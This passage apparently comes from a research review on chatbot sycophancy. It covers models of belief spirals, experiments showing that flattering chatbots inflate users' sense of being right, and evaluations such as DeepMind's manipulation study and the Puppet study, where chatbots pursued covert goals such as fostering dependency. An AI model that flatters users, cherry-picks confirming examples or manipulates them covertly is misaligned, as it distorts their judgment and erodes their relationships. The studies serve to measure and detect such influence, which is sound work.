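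Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, such a user gets no closer to the true rule. She names each hypothesis with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and the chatbot replies with an example that fits the one she named. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have named, the examples match what she already expected to see, so they give her no new information. If she began with a 10% chance of naming the true rule, she still has a 10% chance after any number of rounds. But in any one conversation, the examples keep fitting the hypothesis she happened to name, and she becomes more certain of it.

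The experiment adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that 29 people in the original study tried to discover a rule that 2-4-6 obeyed by proposing other triples of numbers. The rule was "increasing numbers", and only six people got it right the first time they announced an answer. People tend to propose triples that fit their current guess, which is often sensible but works badly when the guess is narrower than the actual rule.

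In the new version, 557 participants recruited online talked to GPT-5.1, and the rule was "three even numbers". Over three rounds they saw a triple, stated a hypothesis, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot, and the share who discovered the rule varied widely:

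- 29.5% with a chatbot that showed even-number triples from a random list, whatever the participant had guessed
- 14.1% with one instructed to show even-number triples that contradicted the participant's hypothesis
- 11.8% with one instructed to validate participants enthusiastically, but not told which triples to show
- 8.4% with one instructed to show even-number triples that confirmed the hypothesis
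- 5.9% with an unmodified chatbot, told only to run the task

Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Between the first and third rounds, it rose by 9.5 points with confirming triples and 5.4 points with the unmodified chatbot, but fell by 20.6 points with contradicting triples and 56.8 points with random ones. Most people in the random group never found the rule, so they were right to lose confidence. More people in that group also dropped out before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% of those who saw confirming triples), but far too few to explain such a large fall.

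Random examples clearly led to far more discoveries than the unmodified chatbot did. This main result also gives some support to the simulations of a chatbot limited to true statements, because every confirming triple obeyed the true rule. Other comparisons are weaker. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting triples was not statistically significant. Batista and Griffiths describe the unmodified chatbot as equivalent to the confirming one, but their test for discovery counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That is a loose standard when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%. Even the 14.1% rate for contradicting triples is within 11.9 points of the unmodified chatbot's.

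It is also unclear whether the unmodified chatbot was flattering anyone. After 2-4-6 and a guess of "going up by two", 8-10-12 is the obvious continuation, and Batista and Griffiths list this kind of coherence, along with simple instruction-following, among the possible causes. The distinction may not matter much to the user, because a chatbot can mislead her by choosing examples that fit her guess without complimenting her. She would then have no flattery to notice.

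### Do the models apply to real people?

The main objection to these models is that real users are not Bayesians and do not get all their evidence from a chatbot. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* raises a similar objection, noting that Chandra and colleagues reduce complex beliefs to a single yes-or-no question and that nobody knows how often the spirals they model happen in practice.

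Chandra and colleagues reply that the ideal reasoner is an upper bound, so if she is vulnerable, it should be no surprise that people are too. This argument works only for people who trust the chatbot as much as she does and have no other information. A stubborn man who barely listens to the chatbot is safer from it than the naive Bayesian, even though he reasons worse.

The feedback loop itself does not depend on Bayes' rule. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, obtain a similar one from equations that physicists use for systems with positive feedback. They write H for the strength of a user's leaning, which is positive towards the false view and negative towards the true one. If she has no prior bias either way, her leaning changes at the rate

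dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

where r measures her natural pull back towards being undecided, and a is the chatbot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her own fondness for flattery. If a is less than 2r, any leaning fades. If a is greater than 2r, being undecided is unstable, and the slightest leaning grows into a firm conviction. In their model, strong and genuine outside evidence can reverse a false conviction, although this is harder when the chatbot cherry-picks facts. The model involves no data from real users. It also cannot show that awareness protects people, because it assumes that an informed user's fondness for flattery is close to zero.

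In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) suggests that other people may absorb a user's bias instead of providing outside evidence that corrects it. He extended the model by Chandra and colleagues so that the user later talks to a friend who assumes she is an ordinary honest informant. Informed users almost never became deluded themselves, yet they affected their friends' beliefs 85–95% as much as naive users did.

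Konigsberg interprets this as a quiet bias that spreads because moderate views raise no suspicion. But he compared the friend's beliefs with what they would have been if the user had consulted an impartial chatbot. An informed user who has learned nothing has little truth to pass on, so much of the effect may come from the friend missing knowledge rather than absorbing falsehoods. The user in his model also never learns anything from the friend, so the model doesn't show whether the woman who cancelled on her friend would benefit from talking to her sister.

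The strongest evidence against treating the models as forecasts is an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In it, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, instructed to behave like an ordinary consumer chatbot. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than when they decided alone, whereas a spiral would have widened it. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

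The likely reason is that the chatbot also told people things they had overlooked. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a flattering reply contains a single claim, which supports the user whenever possible. The real chatbot raised about three opposing considerations for every five supporting ones. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed it to make participants feel confident in their leanings, the supporting share rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared. Flattery pushed people in the direction the models predict, but useful information outweighed or cancelled out its effect.

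Talking to either version of the chatbot made participants more certain that they had chosen well, and the more sycophantic version raised their certainty more. On questions with a right answer, however, the more sycophantic version reduced their errors less, although this difference was not always significant. The conversations were brief and mostly about impersonal decisions. A person who spends weeks discussing her own conduct with a chatbot, and hears few opposing views, is closer than these participants were to the situation in the models.

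The models show that a flattering chatbot can mislead someone who is neither gullible nor careless, even without stating anything false, though they do not predict how many people it will mislead. They also show why such a person would struggle to recognise the influence. If she reviews her reasoning, she will find each step sound, because her mistake was in what she assumed about the chatbot. Its agreement would not alert her either, since she would also expect it to agree if she were right.

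To tell these possibilities apart, she needs evidence from outside the conversation. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several separate conversations about a question she is undecided about, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the chatbot supports both conclusions, it may be following her lead. This could help her notice the flattery, but it would not show how far her own view had already moved.

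## How researchers measure influence that people may not notice

To show that an influence was hidden, researchers have to combine two kinds of evidence. Randomised experiments can estimate how flattery affects a group, but not how it affects any one person in it. Researchers also need people's own reports, because only individuals can say whether they noticed anything.

One person's change of mind after talking to a chatbot is weak evidence of manipulation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had people rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. When the chatbot had no hidden aim, ratings rose by only 1.4 points on average, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ from the average, was 22 points. A participant who moves 10 points towards the view a manipulative chatbot is promoting might easily have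 moved that far after talking to one with no hidden aim.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments on this question have roughly the same six steps:

1. Participants answer the question of interest, for example how far they were in the right in a quarrel. With this baseline, researchers can measure change and will not mistake an old difference between people for a new one.
2. Researchers assign each participant to a chatbot at random. This rules out the possibility that people who already think well of themselves chose the flattering one.
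3. Participants talk to the chatbot, usually for a set number of messages, so that the groups have similar amounts of exposure.
4. Participants answer the first question again. Some will have changed their minds just from thinking about the matter, but this happens in both groups, so researchers can subtract it.
5. Participants answer an awareness probe about what they thought the chatbot was doing. It has to come after step 4, because it could make them suspicious and alter their answers. It also has to come before the debrief, after which anyone can claim to have known.
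6. Researchers reveal the purpose of the study. This debrief is an ethical duty after a deception, but it can also serve as a test. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, revealed the chatbot's hidden aim and then asked participants to rate its advice again, while Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let participants reconsider whether to keep a book or take cash.

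Participants who give a baseline answer may remember it and repeat it later to seem consistent, which would hide some of the influence. They may also guess from the baseline question what the study is about. Smith and colleagues put other questions between the baseline and the conversation to make the baseline less prominent. Researchers can also skip the baseline for some participants and see whether their final answers differ from everyone else's.

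The measured effect of flattery depends on what the comparison group did. A chatbot that argues with users may lower their opinion of themselves, so flattery will look more powerful compared with that chatbot than with a neutral one. Comparison with a group that used no chatbot measures the effect of the whole conversation, including any useful information in it.

### Ways of asking what people noticed

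Researchers have used at least five measures of awareness, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Measure | Typical question | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rated objectivity or bias | How balanced were the chatbot's replies? | Noticing, indirectly |
| Open question about the AI's aim | What was the chatbot trying to achieve? | Noticing |
| Naming the steered item | Which products did the chatbot favour? | Noticing, in detail |
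| Self-reported influence | Did the chatbot change your view? | Recognising influence |
| Comparison with outside annotators | Do outsiders see flattery that the user missed? | Failures of noticing |

To measure resistance, which none of these methods does, researchers have to look at how much the original answers changed. If the flattered group's self-ratings rise no more than the other group's, flattery has had no average effect, whatever the participants say about it.

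Ratings of objectivity are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A user may call a chatbot biased because she found it irritating, or balanced because it agreed with her. Even a direct question about sycophancy can be ambiguous. Participants in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) rated a standard chatbot 4.6 and a personalised one 4.4 on a nine-point scale of sycophancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper counts more than half of the participants as reporting sycophantic tendencies, but it includes everyone who gave a rating of 5, the neutral point, or higher.

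An open question avoids suggesting to people that the assistant may have been biased. Smith and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words what the assistant had been trying to achieve. But people leave things out, so open questions probably miss some who noticed the influence. The woman who cancelled on her friend, for example, might write "helping me think it through" even if she had noticed the flattery. Researchers also have to decide whether an answer such as "it wanted me to feel better" is a complaint about flattery or an expression of thanks.

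Salvi and colleagues used a stricter test, which distinguished participants who noticed bias from those who only suspected it. Participants chose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored, then said whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, towards which books. Each participant's score was the proportion of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to push the sponsored books, 22.3% of participants reported bias and 80.1% of their identifications were correct, for an overall score of 17.9%. When a search engine listed sponsored books first, only 24.4% of the identifications by those who reported bias were correct, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

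But the score treats everyone who reported no bias as having noticed nothing. *The Validity of d′ Measures* describes the same problem in research on subliminal perception, where people often don't report what they perceived because they lack confidence in it. Many researchers in that field therefore make every participant choose between alternatives, even if they feel they are guessing. This doesn't always reveal more awareness. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* describes experiments with briefly shown patterns in which objective tests indicated less awareness than participants reported. Flattery also has no obvious equivalent of a sponsored book for participants to pick out.

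Self-reported influence is the only direct measure of recognition in the table, and it is the most vulnerable to the problems that Nisbett and Wilson described. Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want (a demand effect). A yes-or-no question also misses partial recognition. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, participants noticed that the gap between their opinion and the chatbot's had narrowed, but greatly underestimated by how much. If researchers have a baseline, they can ask participants to recall their original answer and compare it with the record, as Goethals and Reckman did with students' views on busing.

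The wording and order of questions matter too. Shen and colleagues began well by asking an open question about whether and why the participant's view had shifted. But they then asked whether the chatbot had been pushing the participant towards a harmful decision, and later how manipulative it was, explaining that "manipulative" meant having a hidden incentive. These questions might well lead someone who had suspected nothing to become suspicious. Including a group whose chatbot has no hidden aim helps, because it shows how many people report manipulation when there is none.

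Outside annotators may see flattery that the user missed, because they are not being flattered and have no stake in the conversation. But annotators can also disagree with each other. When two of the researchers on Smith's team independently labelled manipulative tactics in 100 replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since trained readers can disagree this much, a user who disagrees with them has not necessarily missed anything.

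### Comparing awareness with chance

In this example with invented figures, people rate themselves on a seven-point scale before and after a conversation. Ratings rise by 0.5 points with a flattering chatbot and 0.1 with a neutral one, so the effect of flattery is 0.4 points. Asked afterwards whether the AI changed how they see themselves, 30% of the flattered group and 25% of the neutral group say yes. Because the two shares are so close, the 30% can't be read as the proportion who recognised the influence of flattery.

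Psychologists summarise such a comparison with a number called d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Imagine that everyone has some inner sense of having been changed, and says yes when it is strong enough. The strength varies from person to person in a bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the two groups' curves, measured in standard deviations. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the curve:

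d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.25) = −0.52 − (−0.67) ≈ 0.15

A d′ of 0 means the answers contain no information about which chatbot a person used, and a d′ of 0.15 means they contain very little. At 0.15, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who felt more strongly that they had been changed would be the flattered one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a d′ of 1, the figure would be 76%.

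The measure d′ is useful because it separates sensitivity from willingness to say yes. If a more suggestive question raised the figures to 60% and 54%, many more people would seem to have recognised the influence, but d′ would still be about 0.15.

With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this d′ would be about −0.11 to 0.41, so the study could not distinguish a complete lack of awareness from modest awareness. The effect may also vary widely between people. If flattery raised the scores of one person in ten by 4 points and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would still be 0.4. Even if everyone affected recognised the influence, the proportion saying yes could rise by at most 10 percentage points. The observed rise of 5 percentage points would then mean that at least half of them had recognised it. A low d′ is therefore good evidence of hidden influence only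 if the influence was widespread.

### Why researchers should not pick out the "unaware"

An apparently simpler approach is to take only the participants who said they noticed nothing and check whether flattery still changed their self-ratings, but some of them will be misclassified. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 387 of 2,004 participants (about a fifth) gave an answer that did not match whether their search page had included an AI summary, even though the question was about something on the screen.

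Suppose 50 of 100 users noticed a chatbot's flattery, and the awareness question misclassifies 20% of people in each direction. The "unaware" group would then contain 40 people who missed the flattery and 10 who noticed it. An effect in this group would not prove that the flattery worked on people who missed it.

Research on unconscious perception has long struggled to establish whether participants are unaware. *Regressive research* traces the practice of selecting unaware participants after an experiment to more than a century ago, and gives an example in which scores on two awareness tests correlated at only 0.37. *Progressing, not regressing* examined 18 experiments and found that only four had awareness measures that met a common standard of reliability. *What We Talk about When We Talk about Unconscious Processing* adds that researchers use different criteria for calling someone unaware,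 and that in the worst cases the participants may have been aware. These experiments mostly use images or words shown very briefly, but many of them test each person over numerous trials. A chatbot study may ask a single question once, which makes it impossible to calculate how reliable the answer is.

In perception experiments, counting people who saw the image as unaware usually exaggerates unconscious effects, because these people respond to it more strongly. With flattery, the same error could exaggerate or understate hidden influence. If noticing flattery helps people resist it, the misclassified people will make hidden influence look smaller than it is. Selecting participants by their answers also undoes the benefit of random assignment, since people who miss heavy flattery may differ from those who see nothing odd in a neutral chatbot. It is safer to report the effect and the awareness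 rate for everyone in each group.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation evaluation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies. There was one study on each of three topics (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). The model's steering came from instructions rather than from training on engagement.

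About a third of participants talked to a chatbot that had a covert goal, such as promoting one of two investment funds, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a chatbot that also had a covert goal, but the researchers gave it no manipulative tactics to use and told it not to deceive. The remaining participants turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.

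The evaluation separates efficacy, which is how often participants' beliefs or behaviour changed, from propensity, which is how often the chatbot used manipulative tactics. A belief counted as "strengthened" if the participant started out neutral or on the chatbot's side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 40 to 15. It counted as "flipped" if the participant started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. Akbulut and colleagues also recorded behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. This helps check for demand effects, because people may move a slider to please a researcher but are presumably less willing to give up money.

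The table gives the odds of each change in belief relative to the cards, where 1 means no difference.

| Change and type of chatbot | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened, instructed to manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| Strengthened, covert goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Flipped, instructed to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Flipped, covert goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |

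The largest figure, 4.76, means that 49% of these participants strengthened their preference for a fund, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. Behaviour changed less. In finance, 62% of people invested some of their bonus after talking to the chatbot instructed to manipulate, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In public policy, 15% donated, compared with 12%, a difference that could be due to chance.

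The cards were one-sided too, so these figures show how much more persuasive the chatbot was than slanted reading, not its total influence. This matters most in health, where the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by other people. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the one with only a covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on policy beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, but this is a correlation, and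 the chatbot may have used them more on people who were resisting. Counting manipulative tactics would therefore give a company a poor estimate of its chatbot's influence.

The count is uncertain because the language model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. The model would also miss most of what this report covers, because flattery is not among the eight tactics.

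The evaluation's closest measure of awareness is a rating, from 1 to 5, of whether the chatbot gave "a balanced and objective perspective". On public policy, the average was 3.7 for the chatbot with only a covert goal and 3.5 for the one instructed to manipulate. Both were arguing for one side, so participants generally saw them as more balanced than they were. More than tripling the rate of manipulative replies lowered the rating by only about 0.16 standard deviations. In health, the ratings were much lower, at 2.5 and 2.6, but participants there also found the chatbot repetitive, unhelpful and less knowledgeable, so the low ratings may reflect either awareness that it was one-sided or just dislike of it.

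### The Social Sycophancy Scale

DeepMind's researchers measured what happened to the listener. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, instead set out to measure how sycophantic a chatbot is in conversations that have no right answer. They wrote 30 statements based on earlier research and dictionary definitions of sycophancy. Over three studies with 877 people in total, participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated how well the statements described the chatbot. The researchers then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, to reduce the list to eight statements in three groups:

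- Uncritical Agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question the user's assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user.

In the second and third studies, some chatbots were instructed to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. On the five-point scale, readers gave the flattering ones an average of 4.1 and the challenging ones 2.7 in the second study, and 3.9 and 2.9 in the third. The differences are very large, but the test was easy because no chatbot in either study was neutral. Readers might find it much harder to tell mild flattery from ordinary politeness. The three-factor structure fitted the data from the third study reasonably well, although one standard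 measure of fit was slightly outside the usual limit.

When three language models used the scale to rate 838 conversations, their ratings also distinguished the two kinds of chatbot. This suggests that researchers could use the scale on far more text than people could read. Each model rated each conversation only once, so it is unclear how stable the ratings are.

Results from the scale make it harder to use trust as a sign of whether people noticed flattery. Readers trusted a chatbot less when they rated it as more obsequious, but more when they rated it as more excited. Ratings of uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust, so a user can apparently notice that a chatbot agrees with everything and trust it no less. The scale also does not measure whether the agreement was deserved, so a chatbot that supports a user who is right will score higher for uncritical agreement than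 one that wrongly disagrees with her.

All the ratings came from people reading someone else's conversation. Rehani and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be less visible to its recipient, because a person who thinks her own view makes sense will see agreement with it as appropriate. They did not test this, but a study could do so by having users rate their own conversations on the eight statements and having strangers rate the same conversations. If users consistently gave lower scores, they would probably be missing some of the sycophancy, although they also know facts about their own lives that the strangers don't.

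### The Puppet study

Shen and colleagues studied conversations closer to everyday advice. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant chose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, about a topic such as money, careers or loneliness, and then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The researchers call their classification of manipulative tactics and hidden incentives "Puppet".

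Two-thirds of participants talked to a chatbot instructed to pursue a hidden incentive, in either a harmful or a beneficial version. The incentive most relevant to engagement optimisation was dependency. In the harmful version, the chatbot encouraged emotional reliance on itself and played down support from other people, while in the beneficial version it encouraged balanced use. Other incentives included getting the user to spend money or reveal private information. Half of the chatbots in each category (harmful, beneficial and no hidden incentive) also had a detailed profile of the participant, which made six groups.

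Participants rated a statement related to the incentive, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. With a hidden incentive, whether harmful or beneficial, beliefs moved an average of 5.8 points in the intended direction, compared with 1.4 points without one. Nearly all of this shift came from the harmful versions, which moved beliefs by 9.7 points without a profile and 10.4 with one. The profiles made no significant difference. The beneficial versions had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that many people already held the beneficial beliefs and so had little room to move, which means the result does not show that harmful advice is inherently more persuasive.

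The study also tested whether influence is visible in the text of a conversation. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion to all 1,035 conversations, and compared the results with how much each participant's belief had changed. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the size of the change, and only weakly (0.14). Language models did better when asked to predict the participant's final rating directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. Outside annotators may therefore correctly identify flattery or manipulation that had no effect on the user, and overlook a harmless-looking reply that changed the user's belief.

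The researchers asked participants how manipulative the chatbot had been and whether their views had shifted, but do not report the answers. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the chatbot's influence participants failed to notice, though it is good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden incentive can influence beliefs.

### Long-term use

All three instruments are based on single conversations, and none measured how people saw themselves. Researchers could easily replace a belief about overwork with a rating of one's own conduct, but extending the experiments to months of use would be harder. The existing results do not show whether small changes add up, fade by the next day or stop once users tire of compliments. They also do not show whether people get better at noticing flattery with practice or come to regard it as normal.

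A longer experiment would face problems that a short one avoids. Participants who find the flattery irritating may drop out, leaving those who like it. Asking every week whether the chatbot is biased would teach people to look for bias, while asking only at the end would rely on their memory of conversations from months earlier. The neutral group may also use other chatbots. Chat histories that users donate to researchers cover longer periods, but those users were not randomly assigned to their chatbots.

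## Experiments on whether AI changes how people judge themselves

Researchers have tested whether a conversation with a chatbot changes how people rate their own traits, how right they think they were in a quarrel, which values they say they hold and how certain they are of their choices. The results conflict. Most of these experiments used a commercial chatbot instructed to flatter users, but some also tested it without that instruction.

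### Feeling better than average

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that brief conversations with flattering chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o, and gave the ratings again:

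- The flattering version had instructions to validate the participant's perspective.
- The disagreeable version had instructions to question the participant's beliefs and raise other perspectives.
- The unprompted version had no special instructions.
- The control version talked about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini.

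The conversations were about politics, so a chatbot's approval of people's political opinions apparently made them think better of themselves in general. They also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both kinds were following instructions on how to respond to participants' views. Users who rely on their own sense of whether a chatbot is biased may therefore become suspicious only when it disagrees with them.

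Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, looked for the same inflation over a longer period and did not find it. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot talked to it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Because chatbots tend to flatter even when not told to, they passed the neutral version's replies through the model a second time to remove any validating language.

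At the end, people in the flattering group rated themselves against the average person 0.06 standard deviations more favourably than people in the neutral group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.17, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. The difference was slightly larger, at 0.11, when people compared themselves with specific people in their lives, but this too could be due to chance. Flattery also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility.

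Both findings may be correct. Ibrahim and colleagues measured self-ratings in a survey at the end of the three weeks, so they could have missed a boost that faded soon after each conversation. Their participants also discussed things they were unsure about, while Rathje and colleagues' participants discussed political opinions, which many people hold with some pride. So far, there is reasonable evidence that flattery can briefly raise people's general opinion of themselves, but not that the effect accumulates.

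### Being in the right

The evidence is stronger for AI's effect on how far people believe they are in the right. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published three studies in *Science* with a total of 2,405 participants. Two used written scenarios adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked four posts in which readers had condemned the writer but GPT-4o's response had supported the writer. Participants imagined being the writer, without knowing the readers' verdict, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third study, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it live with a chatbot for eight rounds.

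Participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the estimated effect of talking to a flattering AI, or reading its responses, compared with a disapproving one.

| Study | Participants | Self-perceived rightness | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, with the reply's style varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
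| Scenarios, with the reply's supposed source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people already have settled views about their own quarrels. Even so, the average was about 5.2 with the flattering chatbot and 4.2 with the other, and an increase of 1.03 is large for one conversation. The effect on willingness to repair was about half as large, so some people who became surer they were right may still have been prepared to apologise.

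Participants' own writing supports these ratings. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, but it is some evidence that participants were not just changing their ratings to please them. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. This may partly explain the effect, since the woman who cancelled on her friend would find it easier to feel blameless if nobody reminded her that the friend had paid for the room.

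Flattering replies had similar effects on how right participants thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, whether the style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated its advice as worse than those who were told the same reply came from a person, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

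In the study that varied the supposed source, flattery had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, both in raising their belief that they were right and in lowering their willingness to repair. Cheng and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity amplifies the effect. This is plausible, but participants rated objectivity after reading the reply and were not randomly assigned to see it as objective, so some may have called it objective because it had already persuaded them.

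In the live chat, participants with the flattering chatbot also rated its replies higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. The 13% figure measures intentions, not actual return visits.

The most important limitation, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that none of the studies had a neutral baseline. The comparison chatbot told people they had behaved badly, so its disapproval may account for some of the 1.03-point gap. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

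Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot in an additional study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who used the flattering version blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral version, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This is some evidence that disapproval contributed a good deal to the earlier results. But blame is an imperfect measure of whether people think they are right, since they can hold both sides responsible or neither. The neutral version may also have influenced people in the same direction as the flattering one, if they took neutral replies as approval.

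### Values and relationships

A chatbot that has not been told to flatter people may also influence how they describe themselves. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that strangers had posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner did not want to live. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, which asks how much they resemble the people in a series of short descriptions.

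Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three-quarters of participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The others read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Compared with the readers, those who talked to a chatbot shifted towards values concerned with their own interests and away from values concerned with other people and social order. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and was similar for all three chatbots.

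Most of this came from higher scores on self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power. Participants gave higher ratings overall, so their concern for others fell mainly relative to their other values, and they did not report caring much less about others. The difference from the readers had disappeared by the third dilemma, which participants dealt with alone.

Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict who had shifted. Seven ratings, including trust, likeability and the quality of the replies, together explained only 7.5% of the variation in the shift. That could be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest relationship. The cause of the shift is also unclear. The conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time thinking about the dilemma could have contributed. Rahman and colleagues also did not measure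 whether the chatbots flattered anyone. The result suggests that a brief, apparently balanced conversation can temporarily change how people describe themselves.

Flattery may also affect how people judge their relationships. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the flattering group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people, but they felt better understood by their chatbot than the neutral group did. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group, this gap was only 0.13 points, and it statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This analysis cannot establish that the narrower gap caused the lower satisfaction, and satisfaction was not one of the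 study's main outcomes.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the flattering version made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them. It also made them more likely to feel that they had talked the problem through enough. These effects are small, but they matter for detection because other people can offer a second opinion. If the woman feels that the chatbot has settled the question of her cancelled weekend, she has less reason to raise it with her sister, who might have told her to apologise.

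### Decisions and opinions

The main contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that talking to a measurably sycophantic chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial leanings. The gap between people who leaned in opposite directions narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, and in 10 of these the narrowing was at least marginally significant. The only widening that was at least marginally significant was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, and one such result in 30 decisions could easily occur by chance.

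The narrowing extended beyond technical problems on which a chatbot could simply correct a mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in narrowing between moral decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and other decisions, or between decisions with a right answer and those that depended on personal preference. People who used AI at least weekly showed more narrowing than people who used it less, the opposite of what one would expect if heavy users were especially easily led.

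The study's findings on self-assessment are less reassuring than its findings on choices. Talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a right answer and 0.12 on questions without one. On questions with a right answer, their errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, so they had some reason to be more certain, but on the others there is no way to check whether the added certainty was justified. Conlon and Schwardmann take the added certainty as a sign that people found the conversations informative. However, the more sycophantic version increased certainty more and accuracy less than the ordinary chatbot did, so certainty seems to be a poor measure of how much people have learned.

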